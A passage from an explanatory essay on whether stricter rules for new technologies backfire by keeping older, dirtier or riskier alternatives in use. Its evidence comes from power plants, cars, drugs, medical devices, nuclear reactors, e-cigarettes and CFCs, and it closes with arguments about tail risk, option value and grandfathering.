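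The published figure is the better one to use, and the researchers call it conservative. But the damage estimate changed 26-fold between versions, so the dollar amount is much less certain than the direction of the effect on retirement and running hours, which was the same in both.

### Older plants without clearly dirtier air

Earlier studies of power plants also found that regulation delayed replacement, but their results differed on whether the delay increased pollution. Maloney and Brady (1988), whose work Stavins reviews, found that companies invested less in new plants where air-quality regulation was stricter. For sulphur dioxide, they concluded that the delay had been "detrimental to the improvement of the environment". This means that the delay reduced the improvement from stricter regulation, which is a weaker claim than saying that the regulation left the air dirtier than no regulation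 would have.

Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993) found less evidence of environmental harm. They studied power companies between 1969 and 1983 and estimated that regulation had increased the age of plants by more than 22 percent, but they mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions. In their study, keeping older plants in use longer did not reverse the gain over weaker regulation, and there was little sign that it reduced that gain.

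Old plants may not have been much dirtier than new ones in those years. Stavins notes that coal plants became more fuel-efficient during the 1960s but stopped improving in the 1970s, and some new units may have been less efficient than older ones. The period also ended early in the history of New Source Review. Coal boilers take years to build, so few of those that needed scrubbers under the 1977 law could have been running for long by 1983.

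Both studies also measured regulation indirectly, by how much a state's air-quality agency spent. States that spent more may differ from others in many ways, including how old and dirty their industry was to begin with. Bialek-Gregory and her co-authors compared individual exempt and non-exempt boilers, which is a better test of the exemption itself.

Bushnell and Wolfram (2006), in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, examined how New Source Review affected existing coal plants. According to Heutel's summary, the exemption reduced capital spending at these plants but had no effect on their operating costs, fuel efficiency or emissions. Owners seem to have held back investment, as one would expect if they feared losing the exemption. The expected harm to performance did not appear when these plants were compared with plants that had no exemption to protect, so there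 was no sign that the lower investment reduced the gain in air quality.

This result is consistent with the finding that exempt boilers stayed open longer. An owner can keep a plant running for another ten years without changing its emissions, and the effect on total pollution depends on what would have replaced it. In Heutel's simulation, the replacement would usually have been another coal boiler, so lower investment did not lead to higher emissions.

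The studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Nelson and his co-authors asked what happened as regulation became stricter. Heutel simulated a modest change in the strictness of a federal rule that still exempted old boilers. Bialek-Gregory and her co-authors asked what would have happened if old boilers had faced the same rule as new ones.

### Factories and other countries

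New Source Review covers factories as well as power stations. Becker and Henderson (2000) studied several manufacturing industries between 1963 and 1992. According to Stavins, they found that the programme significantly reduced the number of new plants and kept old ones in business. Among makers of organic industrial chemicals, exempting old plants helped more of them survive, including some that would otherwise have been unprofitable.

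Becker and Henderson concluded that air quality improved more slowly as a result. They argued that existing plants would have installed pollution controls much earlier under a policy that treated plants of all ages more alike. By their account, displacement reduced the gain compared with such a policy, but they did not conclude that factories polluted more than they would have with no rule.

Exempting old plants from strict rules does not keep older equipment in use in every industry. Heutel reports that Levinson (1999) compared printing and paint factories in states that exempted old plants with those in states that did not, and found no significant difference in the age of their equipment. This may be because of the cost of compliance. The EPA estimated that pollution controls made up 20 to 27 percent of the capital cost of coal units that needed scrubbers. If the rules for printing and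 paint factories were cheaper to meet, an exemption would give owners less reason to keep old equipment.

A strict rule may also hold back a technology that is already clean. A combined heat and power system burns fuel in a turbine to produce electricity and uses the waste heat in a factory or building. With a modern gas turbine, it can emit far less nitrogen oxide than the old boiler and separate power station it replaces. But New Source Review required such systems to have additional exhaust controls.

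Swift (2000) estimated that these controls cost more than $25,000 for each ton of pollution they removed, 25 to 75 times the cost of cuts available at existing sources. He found that the rules discouraged companies from installing the systems. The case resembles the earlier arithmetic, in which a rule is most likely to backfire when it slightly improves something already much cleaner than the alternative. However, Swift's cost estimate does not establish that total pollution rose. Stavins adds that it is hard to tell how much of the problem came from treating new sources more strictly and how much from requiring a particular kind of equipment.

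Evidence from other countries suggests that delayed retirement is not unique to American law. Coysh and co-authors (2020) compared coal-fired power plants across countries and, according to Bialek-Gregory and colleagues, found that plants retired at a significantly greater age where the rules for old and new plants differed more. Countries also differ in many other ways that affect when a plant closes, so this is weaker evidence of cause than a comparison of boilers within one country. Retirement age alone also does not show whether the stricter rules improved or worsened air quality overall.

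Bialek and Weichenrieder (2021) studied whether foreign investors entered a country by buying an existing business or by building a new one. The investors' choices were consistent with substantial exemptions for existing plants. If an exemption stays with a plant when it is sold, an investor has a reason to buy the old plant instead of building a cleaner one.

### Cars and the Gruenspecht effect

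Cars wear out faster than power plants, so a strict rule for new cars should cover most of the fleet sooner than one for new power plants would. Until then, the Gruenspecht effect, described earlier, can keep old cars on the road, because when new cars are more expensive, more used cars are worth repairing.

Gruenspecht (1982) estimated how large this effect would be for the 1981 American exhaust standards, which tightened limits on carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides. He used market data to estimate how strongly car sales and scrapping respond to prices, and combined the results with an independent estimate of how much the standards added to the cost of a new car. Stavins reports that by this calculation the standards reduced new-car sales by 2 to 5 percent over their first five years.

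The standards' effect on emissions differed by pollutant. Carbon monoxide emissions were at first slightly higher than they would have been without the standards, then lower. Hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2 percent higher at first but 15 percent lower by 1990. Nitrogen oxide emissions were lower throughout. Six years after the standards took effect, emissions of all three pollutants were lower.

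Displacement therefore made emissions of two pollutants higher than they would have been under the earlier standards, but only for a few years. It may have reduced the gain for nitrogen oxides but did not reverse it. The long-run improvement in carbon monoxide was also much larger than the early loss. If total emissions would otherwise have stayed roughly constant, one year at 4.5 percent below that level more than offsets four years at 1 percent above it.

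These figures are estimates from a model of how owners respond to prices, not measurements of the extra pollution. An increase of 1 or 2 percent is small enough that a modest error in the estimated response could account for all of it. Such an error is less likely to overturn the finding that the standards delayed part of the improvement.

The delay may have grown since then. Stavins wrote in 2005 that the average life of a car on American roads had nearly doubled in twenty-five years, which lets owners put off buying a new one for longer. He also cites Crandall, Gruenspecht and two co-authors (1986), who warned that a policy aimed only at new cars depends on people buying them. If sales fall for some other reason, such as a recession, the air improves more slowly than planned. In places without inspections, the policy also gives owners no reason to keep the pollution controls on their cars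 working.

Fuel-economy standards raise the same problem. Jacobsen and van Benthem estimate that people keeping older cars longer reduced the gain from tightening the standard by only about a seventh.

A petrol tax would avoid this problem, because it makes old cars more expensive to drive as well as new ones. Studies from around 1990 estimated that fuel-economy standards cost society 41 to 63 cents for each gallon saved, compared with 8 cents for a small petrol tax. Stavins cautions against making too much of the difference, because the standards were much stricter than the tax and each additional gallon saved tends to cost more than the one before. The standards also have disadvantages unrelated to the age of cars.

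Gruenspecht did project that one Californian rule would increase pollution. In 1990 the state's air regulator required a share of the cars sold there in 1998 to produce no exhaust emissions. At the time, this meant that carmakers would have to sell electric cars at a loss and recover the money by charging more for other cars. In a 2001 analysis, which Stavins summarises, Gruenspecht calculated that purchases of new cars would fall by 2 to 3 percent and that people would keep more old cars, whose additional pollution would more than cancel the benefit of the electric ones.

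The requirement to sell electric cars was projected to increase pollution compared with having no such requirement. A limited number of electric cars would have only slightly reduced the emissions of the average new car, while buyers of all new cars would have paid more. This is weaker evidence than a measured increase would be, because it is a projection for a requirement that the state later abandoned in its original form.

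A government can also keep a strict standard for new cars and pay people to scrap old ones. Gruenspecht calculated in 1982 that a $250 payment for scrapping a 15-year-old car would produce cleaner air than either the 1981 standards alone or no new standards. In 1991 the consultancy DRI/McGraw-Hill compared programmes for retiring old cars early with fuel-economy standards. It found that early retirement would reduce both fuel use and emissions more, and at lower cost, although its advantage would shrink over time.

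## What happened when new drugs, reactors and e-cigarettes faced stricter rules?

New drugs and nuclear reactors are closer than new boilers to the case of AI replacing people, because they often work differently from what they replace and fail in different ways. A new drug may replace an operation or an older drug, or treat a condition that previously went untreated. A nuclear reactor makes electricity without burning anything, whereas a new boiler does the same job as an old one in much the same way. The effects of stricter rules are also harder to measure in these cases, since a drug that no company developed has no safety record.

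### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

From 1938, American companies had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the agency did not reject the application within sixty days, the company could start selling, so keeping a dangerous drug off the market could depend on one reviewer's judgment. This happened with thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, whose mothers had taken it early in pregnancy. In the United States, an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the market because she thought its testing was inadequate.

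Unapproved thalidomide still reached American patients because companies could hand out drugs for research with almost no supervision. Seidman recounts in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that 1,200 doctors received more than 2.5 million tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients, including 624 reported to be pregnant. Ten babies had deformities after their mothers took these tablets in the first three months of pregnancy. Doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

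In 1962 Congress changed drug law in two main ways. Before testing a drug on people, a company now had to send the FDA its laboratory results and a detailed plan, and get the participants' consent. Before selling the drug, it had to show not only that the drug was safe but also, through well-controlled studies, that it worked.

The second requirement, proof that drugs worked, had little to do with thalidomide, which was a failure of safety. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the market under the old law, and the American injuries came from uncontrolled testing. Congress could have tightened the rules on testing without requiring that proof. It did both at once, so studies of the 1962 law mostly measure their combined effect.

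Drug applications became much longer. The manufacturer Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for a drug it introduced in 1958, 12,370 pages for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 pages for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968. These were different kinds of drug, so the law may not explain all of the growth.

### Peltzman's estimate

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated what the law had cost consumers. He first asked how much money people had wasted on useless drugs before 1962. He reasoned that if companies' exaggerated claims had misled doctors, demand for a new drug would start high and fall as doctors found out it did not work. He compared demand soon after a drug's launch with demand four years later and found little difference. He concluded that little money had been wasted, so the law could not save consumers much.

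Peltzman then looked for losses. Demand for newly launched drugs was lower after 1962, which he attributed to the law's limits on what companies could tell doctors. By his count, companies introduced about 42 new chemical compounds a year between 1951 and 1962, but about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. With fewer new competitors, existing drugs also cost more.

According to Seidman, consumers gained about $100 million a year by spending less on ineffective drugs. They lost $300 million to $400 million a year because fewer drugs and less information reached them, and another $50 million because competition was weaker. The net loss was therefore $250 million to $350 million a year.

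These sums measure consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay for a product and what they actually pay. They do not measure illness or death, so the best-known estimate of the law's cost does not show that the law raised total risk. Peltzman was much more tentative about physical harm. He thought the safest conclusion was that the law had so far neither made drugs significantly safer nor held back any extraordinary treatment, though he suspected that Americans would be better off accepting a higher chance of another thalidomide in return for faster access to major new drugs.

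The FDA and its supporters attacked the estimate at Senate hearings in 1973. The agency pointed out that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962. Peltzman already knew this, but he had modelled how the number of new drugs responded to growth in demand and found that the relationship changed when the law did. The FDA also argued that the number of important new drugs had held steady for 22 years, so only minor products had disappeared. Peltzman later replied that the agency's idea of importance was highly subjective, and that an unpublished version of its own list showed a statistically significant change.

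Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, raised the more damaging objection that sales don't show what a drug is worth. He named one that doctors prescribed often although most experts thought they should hardly use it. Peltzman's method depends on doctors learning from experience, but Seidman notes that they generally learn little that way without large controlled experiments, and that they rely heavily on what manufacturers tell them. A patient who gets better after taking a drug might have got better anyway. Demand could therefore stay steady for four years either because a drug worked or because nobody had noticed that it didn't. If ineffective drugs often went unnoticed, Peltzman's $100 million estimate of the law's benefit is too low.

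FDA officials also said they did not know how to put a dollar value on a child born without arms or legs. Seidman answers that one could leave money out and weigh the injuries that drugs cause against the injuries that delay causes. The FDA saw no point in this, because it denied that the law had kept any valuable drug from Americans.

### Drugs that Britain had first

Nelson repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name a significant drug that Americans lacked, and Peltzman, who was not a pharmacologist, declined to make the case for any. William Wardell, who was a pharmacologist, compared in detail the drugs that Britain and the United States introduced between 1962 and 1971. He assumed that the two countries had regulated drugs much more similarly before 1962 than after, and he found that the United States lagged considerably behind Britain.

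Having more drugs is not necessarily better, so Wardell also reviewed the medical evidence on most of those missing from the United States. He generally concluded that Americans should have had them. British doctors told him the drugs were important, while American doctors were mostly unaware of them. He judged that Britain had suffered little from additional side effects and that the United States had lost more than it gained by being cautious.

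One of his examples, America's delay in approving new heart drugs called beta-blockers, looks different in hindsight. Americans with certain heart conditions could take an older beta-blocker, propranolol, but it was unsuitable for some people with asthma or heart failure. Some of those patients could take practolol or oxprenolol, two newer beta-blockers available in Britain. Practolol later turned out to cause serious eye damage, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. American caution therefore denied some patients a useful drug and protected others from a danger that few people suspected when critics first complained of the delay.

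The 1962 law was only one cause of the delay. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. Staff told Seidman that one official had the power to block them, distrusted everything the companies told him, and believed there were already enough drugs on the market. The agency began removing such bottlenecks in 1970. By 1974 Wardell was telling Congress that the agency had improved markedly, although the law had not changed. A comparison of the two countries therefore reflects how the FDA was managed as well as the law.

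Officials had an incentive to be slow. The FDA's commissioner complained that Congress had held countless hearings on drugs the agency had approved, but that he could not find one on its failure to approve a drug. Patients injured by a bad drug can testify, but, as Huber pointed out, people rarely know about a product they never got.

Peltzman wanted Congress to repeal the 1962 amendments. Wardell wanted to keep advance approval but rely on it less, by releasing some drugs earlier and monitoring the people who took them.

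### Medical devices under lighter review

Later evidence on medical devices comes closer to an experiment, because the FDA has relaxed its rules for some types of device and not for others. The FDA sorts devices into three classes. A company usually needs clinical evidence to sell a Class III device, and the process costs $75 million on average. For a Class II device, the company usually has to show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, at an average cost of $24 million. For a Class I device, the company generally only has to register its factory.

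The FDA puts markedly new devices in Class III because nobody yet knows their risks. According to the Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, the economist Ariel Stern found that even within the approval process, novel devices spend about 34 percent longer in review than their first imitators. As a result, small companies are less likely to be first with a new kind of device.

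Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared medical device types that the FDA moved to a lower regulatory class with similar types that it left alone. The FDA moved twelve types, including some soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. Companies then filed 140 to 315 percent more patents and applications for these devices than expected from the comparison groups. Serious adverse events (deaths, hospitalisations and life-threatening incidents) did not change consistently. But with only twelve device types, the study cannot rule out that hospitalisations rose by enough to matter in Rogers's preferred comparison.

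The results were more surprising for devices that went from Class II to Class I, such as ventilator tubing. Hospitalisations were 61 to 71 percent lower than Rogers would have expected without the change. Deaths appeared to fall by 40 to 70 percent, although each type of device had averaged only 0.2 deaths a year before the change. The prices of outpatient procedures that used the devices fell by 32 percent.

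Rogers's main explanation is that lawsuits replaced the regulator. In the 1990s, a company with a Class II device could often defend itself in court by showing it had complied with the FDA's rules. When a device moved to Class I, the company lost that defence and had more reason to prevent injuries. Larger companies, which had more to lose in court, improved safety more than small ones, which could go bankrupt instead of paying. In 2015 the FDA deregulated another group of devices, whose makers had already lost the defence, and the devices' safety did not change.

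Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, written about an earlier draft, suspects that some of the improvement may come from changes in how adverse events were reported. The FDA's database began to include reports from hospitals in 1991, from distributors and volunteers in 1993, and from manufacturers in 1996. Many of the moves to Class I happened during the same decade. If the new reporting rules affected the deregulated devices and the comparison devices differently, the gap between them could change without any change in safety. There were also few reports in the early years, so the similar trends in that period are weaker evidence that the two groups were comparable.

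The current version of Rogers's paper argues against reporting bias on the grounds that the government strictly enforces the duty to report serious events, and that nothing happened after 2015. Rogers also divided adverse events by the number of procedures for fifteen device types and still found a fall. That calculation corrects for how often doctors used a device, but not for changes in who filed reports. The 2015 result fits Fiedler's suspicion as well as Rogers's explanation, because the expansion Fiedler describes had ended long before then. The large fall in injuries is therefore less certain than the rise in new devices.

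The effect of reclassification also depended on how long a device type had been in use. Rogers estimates that moving a type from Class III to Class II tends to raise the share of reports that involve serious events if the type has been in use for less than about 30 years, and to lower it if the type is older. For moves from Class II to Class I, the threshold is about 63 years. The FDA also chose to reclassify devices that already looked relatively safe. The study therefore supports lighter review for established designs and gives some reason to keep strict review for new ones.

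Rogers in effect estimates *g* in the earlier formula, the harm that a rule prevents per user. For old device types *g* seems to be close to zero or negative, so a strict rule would increase total harm if it left even a few patients with something worse. But the study does not follow those patients, so it cannot show whether they received an older device, had an operation or went untreated while the strict rule was in force.

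### Fewer reactors after Chernobyl

Huber suspected in 1983 that American regulators were pushing electricity production towards the more dangerous fuel, but would not say which fuel that was. Later research suggests that coal is more dangerous than nuclear power, at least as long as reactors do not melt down.

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, studied 34 countries that have had nuclear plants. Before the 1986 Chernobyl accident, the average democracy among them added about one reactor a year. Afterwards it added fewer than one every two years, and later almost none. Across all 34 countries, annual growth in the number of working reactors fell by about 0.3 per country, which adds up to 389 fewer reactors over 38 years.

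The researchers used satellite measurements from the 2000s and 2010s to estimate the effect on air pollution. When a nuclear plant opened, particle pollution over the nearest city fell by more than 15 percent. They converted this into life expectancy and estimated that each plant saved about 816,000 years of life. Multiplying by 389 gave a worldwide loss of about 318 million years of life.

Makarin and his co-authors warn that this number "should not be interpreted literally". The calculation combines a count of reactors (389) with the effect of opening a whole plant (816,000), which often has more than one reactor. It also assumes that countries would have kept building at the earlier pace for almost four decades. And it leaves out the risk of meltdowns at hundreds of additional reactors, which the researchers had no good way to estimate.

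The slowdown may also have kept older reactors in use, much as the Clean Air Act did with boilers. After Chernobyl, the average age of reactors in democracies rose by 3.75 years relative to those in other countries, and some ran past their planned retirement dates. Makarin and colleagues used past accidents to estimate how risk depends on a reactor's age and design generation. They found that the predicted risk in democracies rose by about a quarter of its average level. Blocking new reactors, whether through rules or public opinion, can therefore make nuclear power itself more dangerous.

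It is much less clear how much of this was due to regulation. The researchers describe American licensing as slow and unpredictable. Approval takes six to seven years, and regulators may add requirements after construction has begun. The expected cost of two reactors in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion. But the study compares the years before and after an accident, and public fear, energy prices and construction costs may have changed along with the rules. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) calls the accident just one factor in the industry's troubles. Reactors take years to build, so part of the shortfall in openings in the late 1980s probably resulted from decisions made before the accident.

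Makarin and his co-authors focus more on the role of incumbents. After Chernobyl, American fossil-fuel companies gave more money to congressional campaigns, and members of Congress who received it became more likely to vote against nuclear power. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by the miners' unions made more speeches against nuclear power, but did not talk more about health or clean air in general. This fits the earlier point that established producers benefit from strict rules on newcomers.

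### Germany's closures

Germany provides better evidence on what replaces nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, the German government closed eight of the country's seventeen reactors almost immediately and two more by the end of 2017. It acted because of public pressure, not because the reactors had become more expensive or less safe, so it is easier to attribute what followed to the closures.

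Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, trained a model on hourly electricity market data to predict how much each power station would produce each hour with and without the reactor closures. Coal-fired stations and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* reports that the closures raised output from fuel-burning power stations by 15 percent, imports by 37 percent and wholesale electricity prices by 4 percent.

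When Germany closed reactors, most of the shift from nuclear to coal came from plants that kept burning coal when they would otherwise have cut back. This is easy to miss in the yearly statistics, because coal-fired stations produced about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010 and the country's net exports grew. But Germany more than doubled its renewable capacity over those years, and the new wind and solar power could have replaced coal if the reactors had stayed open.

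The estimated cost of Germany's nuclear phaseout fell between versions of the study. In the 2020 working paper, Jarvis and colleagues put it at $12 billion a year, with more than 70 percent coming from deaths due to air pollution. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* takes its figure from that version. The researchers extended the data to 2019 for the final paper, and *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) puts the health costs at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. The figure of 1,100 deaths may therefore be too high.

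The closures also had benefits, since a closed reactor cannot melt down and produces no more waste. The working paper found that even the largest estimates of these benefits were far smaller than $12 billion a year. The gap is smaller with the €3 billion figure, and Deschenes accepts that the benefits are hard to measure. The closures probably raised total risk over the years the study covers, unless a serious accident was much more likely than the benefit estimates assume.

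Japan also shut down reactors after Fukushima. According to a study that Jarvis and his co-authors cite, electricity became more expensive, people used less of it, and more of them died during very cold weather.

Neither nuclear study measures the effect of a stricter rule on new reactors. The Chernobyl study measures a slowdown in construction that had several causes. The German study measures the closure of existing reactors, the incumbents in this case. It gives a good estimate of how much more harm the substitute does, which is *b* − *a* in the earlier formula. It does not show how many new reactors a stricter licensing rule would prevent, and some unbuilt reactors might have been too expensive under any rule.

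### Two kinds of e-cigarette user

Almost everyone uses electricity, whatever its source, but only some e-cigarette users would otherwise smoke. Others would use nothing, and a tax or a limit on flavours affects both groups. Wansley wrote in 2016 that regulators did not know whether e-cigarettes helped smokers quit.

Whether a tax on e-cigarettes reduces total harm depends partly on how harmful they are compared with smoking. To take invented figures, suppose a year of smoking does 100 units of harm and a year of using e-cigarettes does 10. A tax that stops 50 teenagers who would never have smoked from taking up e-cigarettes prevents 500 units of harm, but each adult who goes back to smoking because of the tax adds 90. The tax then raises total harm if six or more adults go back. If e-cigarettes do 40 units of harm instead of 10, the tax raises total harm only if 34 or more adults go back.

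Teenagers complicate the calculation further. Some might start with e-cigarettes and move on to smoking, and for each of them a tax prevents far more than 10 units of harm. Others might smoke if they could not get e-cigarettes, so the tax harms them. Teenage e-cigarette use would fall in both cases, so researchers also need to know what happened to smoking at the same ages. Cigarette sales alone would not be enough, because they do not show who bought the cigarettes.

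Wansley would let an agency restrict a new product temporarily while it ran randomised experiments. Such experiments could show fairly quickly whether e-cigarettes help smokers quit, but not how decades of use affect the lungs. Even a temporary restriction could keep smokers outside the experiments on cigarettes while they waited for a product that might have helped them.

### How well each case isolates displacement

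To isolate displacement, a study has to separate the effect of a rule from everything else that changed, identify what people used instead, and compare the substitute's harm with that of the regulated product. None of these studies does all three well. The table ranks them from best to worst, mainly by whether they identify the substitute.

| Evidence | What changed | What it shows about the substitute |
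|---|---|---|
| Jarvis and colleagues on Germany | The government closed existing reactors | Which power stations produced more, and the harm from their pollution |
| Wardell on Britain and the United States | American drug law, and how the FDA applied it | Which drugs Americans lacked and what they had instead, but with limited evidence on patients' health |
| Makarin and colleagues on Chernobyl | Reactor building slowed, for several reasons | Air pollution near nuclear plants, extended to reactors that nobody built |
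| Peltzman on the 1962 law | American drug law | The value of lost drugs to buyers, but not the harm from going without them |
| Rogers on devices | The FDA relaxed its rules for some device types | Nothing about what patients used before |

Rogers's study isolates a change in regulation better than the other four but ranks last. The study of Germany ranks first, even though the government there closed nuclear plants instead of tightening the rules for new ones. The e-cigarette figures are only an illustration, so they are not ranked. A study that followed smoking by age group in places that taxed e-cigarettes at different times could rank above all five, because it would measure the rule and the use of a substitute together.

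## When does a new technology deserve the stricter rule?

Huber argued that strict rules on new technologies tend to backfire because new technologies are safer, on average, than the ones they replace. But regulators have to decide how strict to be before they know the harm from each unit of the new technology (*a* in the earlier formula). The case for strictness is strongest when a technology's early record understates *a*, or when nobody can correct a mistake later.

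### Harms that nobody looked for

Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, which could poison people when the machine leaked. From the 1930s manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which do not burn and are hardly toxic. The new gases were safer by every test people then thought to apply.

CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, they survive long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and the chlorine they release destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland discovered the threat to ozone in 1974, when CFCs had been in use for about forty years. In 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production.

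A strict licensing rule would probably not have kept CFCs off the market. An agency in 1930 would have tested whether they were poisonous or flammable, and they would have passed. It could have stopped them only by refusing every gas whose effects it did not fully understand, which would have left sulphur dioxide in home refrigerators for decades. Huber's side can add that industry got rid of CFCs partly by switching to newer chemicals, so a strict enough rule on new chemicals would have prolonged the damage. A narrower rule might have helped by requiring someone to find out where a chemical goes if it does not break down and people will release it in large amounts.

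Flame retardants are a better case for screening. In the 1970s American manufacturers treated children's pyjamas with a chemical called Tris to meet fire-safety rules. It protected children from fire but raised their risk of some cancers, as Rascoff and Revesz recount in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002). After regulators banned Tris from children's clothing in 1977, some manufacturers switched to a closely related chemical, chlorinated Tris. Tests soon showed that it also damaged DNA in bacteria. Such tests cannot show whether the replacement would have caused as many cancers, but they are quick and cheap, and chemists already knew to look for this damage. An agency could therefore have caught the problem before any child wore the pyjamas.

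The best-known story about a harmful substitute turned out to be wrong. Critics of bans often say that the FDA's ban on the sweetener cyclamate pushed people towards another carcinogen, saccharin, and Rascoff and Revesz repeat the story. But Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), count saccharin among the few confirmed cases of regulators acting on a danger that did not exist.

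### Rare disasters

A *tail risk*, a small chance of very large or irreversible harm, is easy to miss in a safety record. Suppose an old technology kills 60 people every year. A new one kills 10, but each year it also has a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that kills 100,000. The new technology's expected toll is 110 deaths a year, almost twice the old one's. But it has a 97 percent chance of running for thirty years without such an accident, and anyone who then compared the two records would think the new one six times safer.

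Huber's claim that new technologies are safer on average is therefore hard to check from experience, because one disaster can outweigh many small improvements. Estimates made in advance may not help much either. Hansen and Tickner cite a 1975 study of American reactors, the Rasmussen report, which put the chance of an accident like the later one at Three Mile Island at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 for each year a reactor runs. For a hundred reactors, that range runs from one accident every two and a half years to one every 250 years. The estimates also left out human error.

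Defenders of Huber's view can reply that old technologies carry tail risks too. Coal has helped to warm the climate, and no licensing agency ever required its users to show that it wouldn't. A tail risk justifies a stricter rule on the new technology only if that risk is worse than the old technology's and the rule would reduce it. For example, an agency can make reactors very expensive without making a meltdown much less likely.

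### What waiting is worth

In a standard example from the economics of irreversible decisions, it is better not to cut down a forest until people know how much it is worth to the environment (summarised in Shavell 2007, *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*). A two-period example shows when the same reasoning applies to a new technology.

Suppose the old option does 10 units of harm in each period. The new one does 4 if it is sound and 44 if it has a hidden flaw, and the chance of a flaw is 10 percent. Its expected harm is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 44 = 8, a fifth less than the old option's. If the regulator learns before the second period whether the new option is flawed, it can choose the new option if it is sound and the old one if it is not. Expected harm in that period is then 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6.

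| Decision | First period | Second period | Total expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old option throughout | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Adopt the new one now, with no way back | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then choose | 10 | 4.6 | 14.6 |
| Adopt now, learn the truth, withdraw it if flawed | 8 | 4.6 | 12.6 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then adopt | 10 | 8 | 18 |

If adoption is permanent, waiting is better, even though the new option is safer on average. Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open until more information arrives *option value*. Here the option value is 3.4, the difference between waiting without learning anything (18) and waiting while learning the truth (14.6).

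However, if the regulator can withdraw the new option, adopting it at once is best, so uncertainty alone is no reason to wait. The decision to use CFCs, by contrast, was irreversible. The most common ones stay in the atmosphere for roughly fifty to a hundred years, and they keep destroying ozone even after a government stops production.

The delay must also produce information. Huber's side can object that it often doesn't, because people learn about many products only by using them. Practolol's damage to patients' eyes became known only because some countries had allowed the drug. Waiting also causes irreversible harm, since the old option does 2 more units of expected harm than the new one in the first period.

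### Acting before people depend on it

A regulator that allows a new technology and plans to restrict it later may be unable to do so. Wansley makes this point about fracking and e-cigarettes, two industries that became politically entrenched while agencies waited for evidence. People also get used to a product, which makes it harder to restrict.

Much of the delay comes from American procedure. An agency has to publish its proposed rule, answer comments, estimate costs and benefits, and defend the result in court, and it can do little of this while the facts are unknown. Companies can also slow the agency by submitting large numbers of comments, because a court may strike down a rule if the agency fails to answer them. Public backlash can also end the opportunity. Wansley warned that one widely reported crash could turn the public against self-driving cars and prevent a safe transition.

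The difficulty of regulating an entrenched technology is a good reason to regulate early, but a weaker reason to regulate a new technology more strictly than the existing one it competes with. The existing technology is usually more entrenched. If a strict early rule keeps the new technology small, it also strengthens the established companies that will later oppose any rule on themselves.

### Leniency towards those who already complied

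Shavell gives a reason to regulate old equipment less strictly than new equipment. Suppose a factory has bought a safety device that cuts the chance of an accident to 7 percent. Later it becomes clear that an accident would cost $700,000. The best device for a danger of that size costs $20,000 and cuts the chance to 5 percent. A new factory should buy it, but the old factory should keep the device it has, because spending $20,000 to lower the chance by two percentage points would reduce its expected accident costs by only $14,000.

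In general, the old factory should keep its device as long as

*c* > (*p*₁ − *p*₂)*h*

where *c* is the cost of the new device, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances of an accident with the old and new devices, and *h* is the harm an accident would do. If an accident would cost $900,000, and the best device for that danger costs $22,000 and cuts the chance to 4 percent, the improvement is worth $27,000 and the old factory should switch.

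Installation costs can reverse the answer. If fitting the device costs another $8,000, the total is $30,000 and the old factory should again keep what it has. But if the factory is already closed for renovation and fitting costs only $1,000, it should switch. Shavell therefore sees some sense in modification triggers, although he considers a company's spending a poor guide to what an upgrade would cost. For example, a factory might spend heavily on a staff canteen without making a cleaner furnace cheaper to fit.

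Shavell acknowledges most of the limits of his argument. It applies to lasting equipment but not to habits such as driving speed, which people can change at any time. It is weaker if the old factory never had any controls, because a new device would remove much more risk. It also weakens with time, as old equipment becomes more expensive to maintain and new controls improve. For this reason, he thinks Congress should not have exempted old power plants indefinitely.

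Stavins's objection also applies to Shavell's basic model, which treats the participants in an activity as fixed and so leaves out owners who keep an old plant running because a new one costs too much. The model supports leniency towards the old factory, but it gives no reason to demand more of a new one than its danger warrants.

### Does displacement reasoning count only bad side effects?

People who make arguments about displacement look for a rule's harmful side effects. Rascoff and Revesz object that rules also have helpful side effects, which almost none of these people count. For example, limits on carbon monoxide from cars were meant to reduce air pollution, but they also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Rascoff and Revesz blame this omission on the method's origins. American opponents of regulation promoted the method in the 1980s and again in the mid-1990s,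 partly to bring costs into decisions where the law did not let agencies weigh them.

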